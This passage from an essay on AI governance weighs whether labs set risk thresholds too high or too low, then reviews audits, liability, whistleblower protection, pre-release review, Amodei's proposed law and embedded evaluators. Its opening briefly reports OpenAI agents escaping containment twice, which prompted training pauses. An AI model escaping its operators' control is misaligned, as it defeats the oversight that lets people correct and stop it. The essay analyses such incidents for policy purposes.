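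There is little evidence so far that AI companies have become used to incidents in this way. If Vaughan's account applied, their responses should have become milder as incidents continued. But OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents escaped a second time, and in October Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations over actions whose impact it considered minimal. However, these incidents all came to light within a few months, while NASA had more than four years to get used to damaged rings. The clearest warning sign came earlier, when all three leading companies weakened or dropped their thresholds for models that can copy themselves, each with a plausible reason.

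### What outsiders and senior staff don't know

Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", in which an organisation's divisions and routines keep people from learning what others know, even if nobody intends to hide it. The senior NASA officials who approved the launch had not heard about the Thiokol engineers' objections. Similarly, for eleven months the people assessing Anthropic's risks didn't know that the company's bioweapon filters were off.

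AI companies also keep secrets deliberately. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 November 2026 that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. Before the disclosure, the public had only rumours. People can't object to the risks of a model they don't know exists, so the company can set its threshold for internal use without any argument from outside.

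Companies have good reason to withhold technical details from the public, since an early description of the attack could have helped criminals. But that risk doesn't justify hiding the existence of a dangerous ability from every outsider who could judge whether the company was handling it well.

### The case that thresholds are too low

Each of these pressures favours too little caution, but a company can also be too careful. Its customers lose when it restricts a useful model, and few of them will ever know what they missed. A company will be blamed if criminals use its model to make a weapon, but not if a biologist fails to discover a drug because the model was restricted. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure only a few years later.

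Recent restrictions have had this drawback, including Fable 5's broad biology filter, OpenAI's limits on Astra and the export controls that kept Mythos 5 from vetted cyber defenders. A rough calculation from Anterola and colleagues' illustrative figures implies that open access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about 13% to the world's annual losses from cybercrime. Restricting such a model is a mistake if the defenders who lose access would have prevented larger losses than that. This seems unlikely while large software makers are among the vetted users, because their fixes protect everyone who installs them. It becomes more plausible once attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere, since the restriction then mainly hinders honest users.

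The two complaints are compatible because they are mostly about different safeguards. A company has more reason to avoid safeguards it has to pay for, such as monitoring all internal use or leaving expensive computers idle, than those that mainly burden its customers, such as crude filters. Self-interest could therefore make its public filters too strict and its internal controls too weak.

### Remedies and the causes they address

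No single remedy addresses all of these causes.

| Remedy | Causes it addresses best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review of a company's risk report | Optimism | Reviewers may see only what the company wrote |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Secrecy, getting used to incidents | They can't stop anything |
| Audits | Getting used to incidents | A company can pass while following a lax policy |
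| Liability | Harm to outsiders | No company could pay for a catastrophe |
| Whistleblower protection | Secrecy | It depends on what staff happen to notice |
| Government review before release | Burden of proof, revenue | It misses internal use |

Outside review has already proved somewhat useful. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February Risk Report but found weak reasoning in it. An optimistic team is unlikely to find such weaknesses in its own argument.

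Audits can go further by checking what a company does as well as what it writes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for rigorous outside assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices. An auditor who tested everywhere people could access a model might have found Anthropic's missing filters months earlier. But an auditor who only checks whether a company follows its policy can't correct a threshold that the policy sets too high. Someone has to judge the policy itself, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) did for twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries.

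Liability is the most direct answer to harm that falls on outsiders, because it makes the company pay. It works well for losses the company can afford, but after a $10 trillion catastrophe a court could collect only a tiny fraction of the damages. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. If one such catastrophe were expected for every thousand of these cases, the extra damages would have to be about $10 billion per case to cover it. Few courts would award that much based on a guess about what might have happened.

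Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every safety law. Mowshowitz agrees but writes that liability "cannot do the job on its own". The reasonable care standard is also weak if every lab sets its threshold too high, because courts often look at what other companies in an industry do, and each lab can point to the others as evidence that it was careful.

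Whistleblowers can reveal what a company would prefer to hide. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They also argued that many AI risks are not yet regulated, so ordinary whistleblower laws, which mostly protect people who report something illegal, were too narrow. California's SB 53 now also protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job involves managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a training engineer who saw something alarming might not qualify. The people who described their fears about unreleased models to Axios in November 2026 did so anonymously, which suggests that many still don't feel free to speak.

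Government review before release gives the decision to people who don't profit from the launch. In June 2026, Amodei proposed modelling it on aviation regulation, with mandatory technical tests and the power to block or reverse a release. When OpenAI paused in August, federal review was voluntary and the government had not published the details, according to Axios. The record so far is poor, since the Commerce Department quickly reversed its approval of Fable 5. Review before release also comes too late to prevent harm from a lab's internal use of a model.

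### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei's essay of 30 November tries to fill that gap. It outlines five principles for legislation, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, summarises:

- Companies would assess the risk of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a training run as well as a release.
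- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- A qualified agency would block models that reached a given capability without matching safety and security.

In September, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a computing limit only slows it down. Parekh thinks the testing and capability rules together come close to a licence to train, and calls this the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

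Having an agency set the threshold most directly addresses the risk that a company would set it too high. The agency would still have to choose how much risk to accept, and it would need staff who understand the models. Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned against choosing between detailed regulation and waiting, because methods for assessing AI risk were immature. It suggested that policymakers encourage companies to develop and revise their practices quickly. An agency that can revise its thresholds fits that advice better than thresholds written into a statute.

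Anthropic is testing a 14-day waiting period, while its chief executive, Amodei, would ask the law to require 60 to 90 days. Competition is an obvious explanation for the difference. But if Amodei's range is roughly right, Anthropic's voluntary wait is too short.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Labs would raise these limits only as they proved their safeguards. Parekh notes that Altman and Brockman named no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement.

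### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", he said, as quoted by VandeHei and Allen. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue pays 0.04% of its revenue, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue has to close. Sacks added that the plan would not work for the many small, custom models that businesses use.

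The rules have real costs, but lawmakers can reduce them by covering only models above a certain capability. Most small custom models would fall below that threshold, whoever made them. Exempting companies because they are small would be riskier. As VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and customise, which leaves them with few guardrails.

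The other half of the charge is that the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, which an exemption wouldn't prevent. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) says Trump is wrong that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. That is a good reason for lawmakers to take advice from people with no stake in either company, but not to reject a rule that would be good whoever proposed it. Amodei's plan also has features that a company seeking protection would probably leave out. It would let the government stop Anthropic's training runs, keep the company liable for harm, and leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

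*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had also asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. They don't need it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since held back some training on their own. A law would matter most for a company unwilling to hold back.

By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed nothing. Democrats will control both houses from January, but a bill would normally still need the signature of a president who has rejected calls for regulation.

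### Reviewers who need the company's permission

Until a law passes, outside evaluators work at a company's invitation. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic chose these evaluators, and it can require them to remove sensitive information from what they publish.

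Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervision. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that the comparison leaves out what makes supervisors effective. According to 凤凰网科技's account of her argument, supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, replace its managers or, in extreme cases, close it, while Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. She said evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the company picks them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security firm XBOW tests unreleased models, agreed that evaluators have no veto. He thinks they can still force a company to make an informed decision by recording a risk it had missed.

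METR's November reports on automated research are the best evidence of how far that influence goes. Anthropic heavily redacted the reports, but METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it publicly questioned the company's position on its July models. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The evaluators may not have caused this change, since Anthropic had already warned investors that it might be imminent. But Anthropic had probably read the findings before it gave that warning, because it had the right to redact them.

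Cotra, who works at METR, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. If they release only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a rigorous evaluator from one the company chose for being friendly. Heavy redaction causes the same problem, because readers have to trust METR's judgement on the evidence that mattered most.

A law could guarantee access, let a regulator choose the evaluators, and make the company justify each redaction to someone else. Those changes would remove most of the dependence on the company's consent. Hill warns that even strong supervision is imperfect, since bank examiners have failed to prevent major collapses and have often been accused of being too close to the banks. Their access also depends on politics. In September 2026, the month in which Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent, the US Comptroller of the Currency, Jonathan Gould, limited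 how many days examiners could spend at the banks they oversee (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*).
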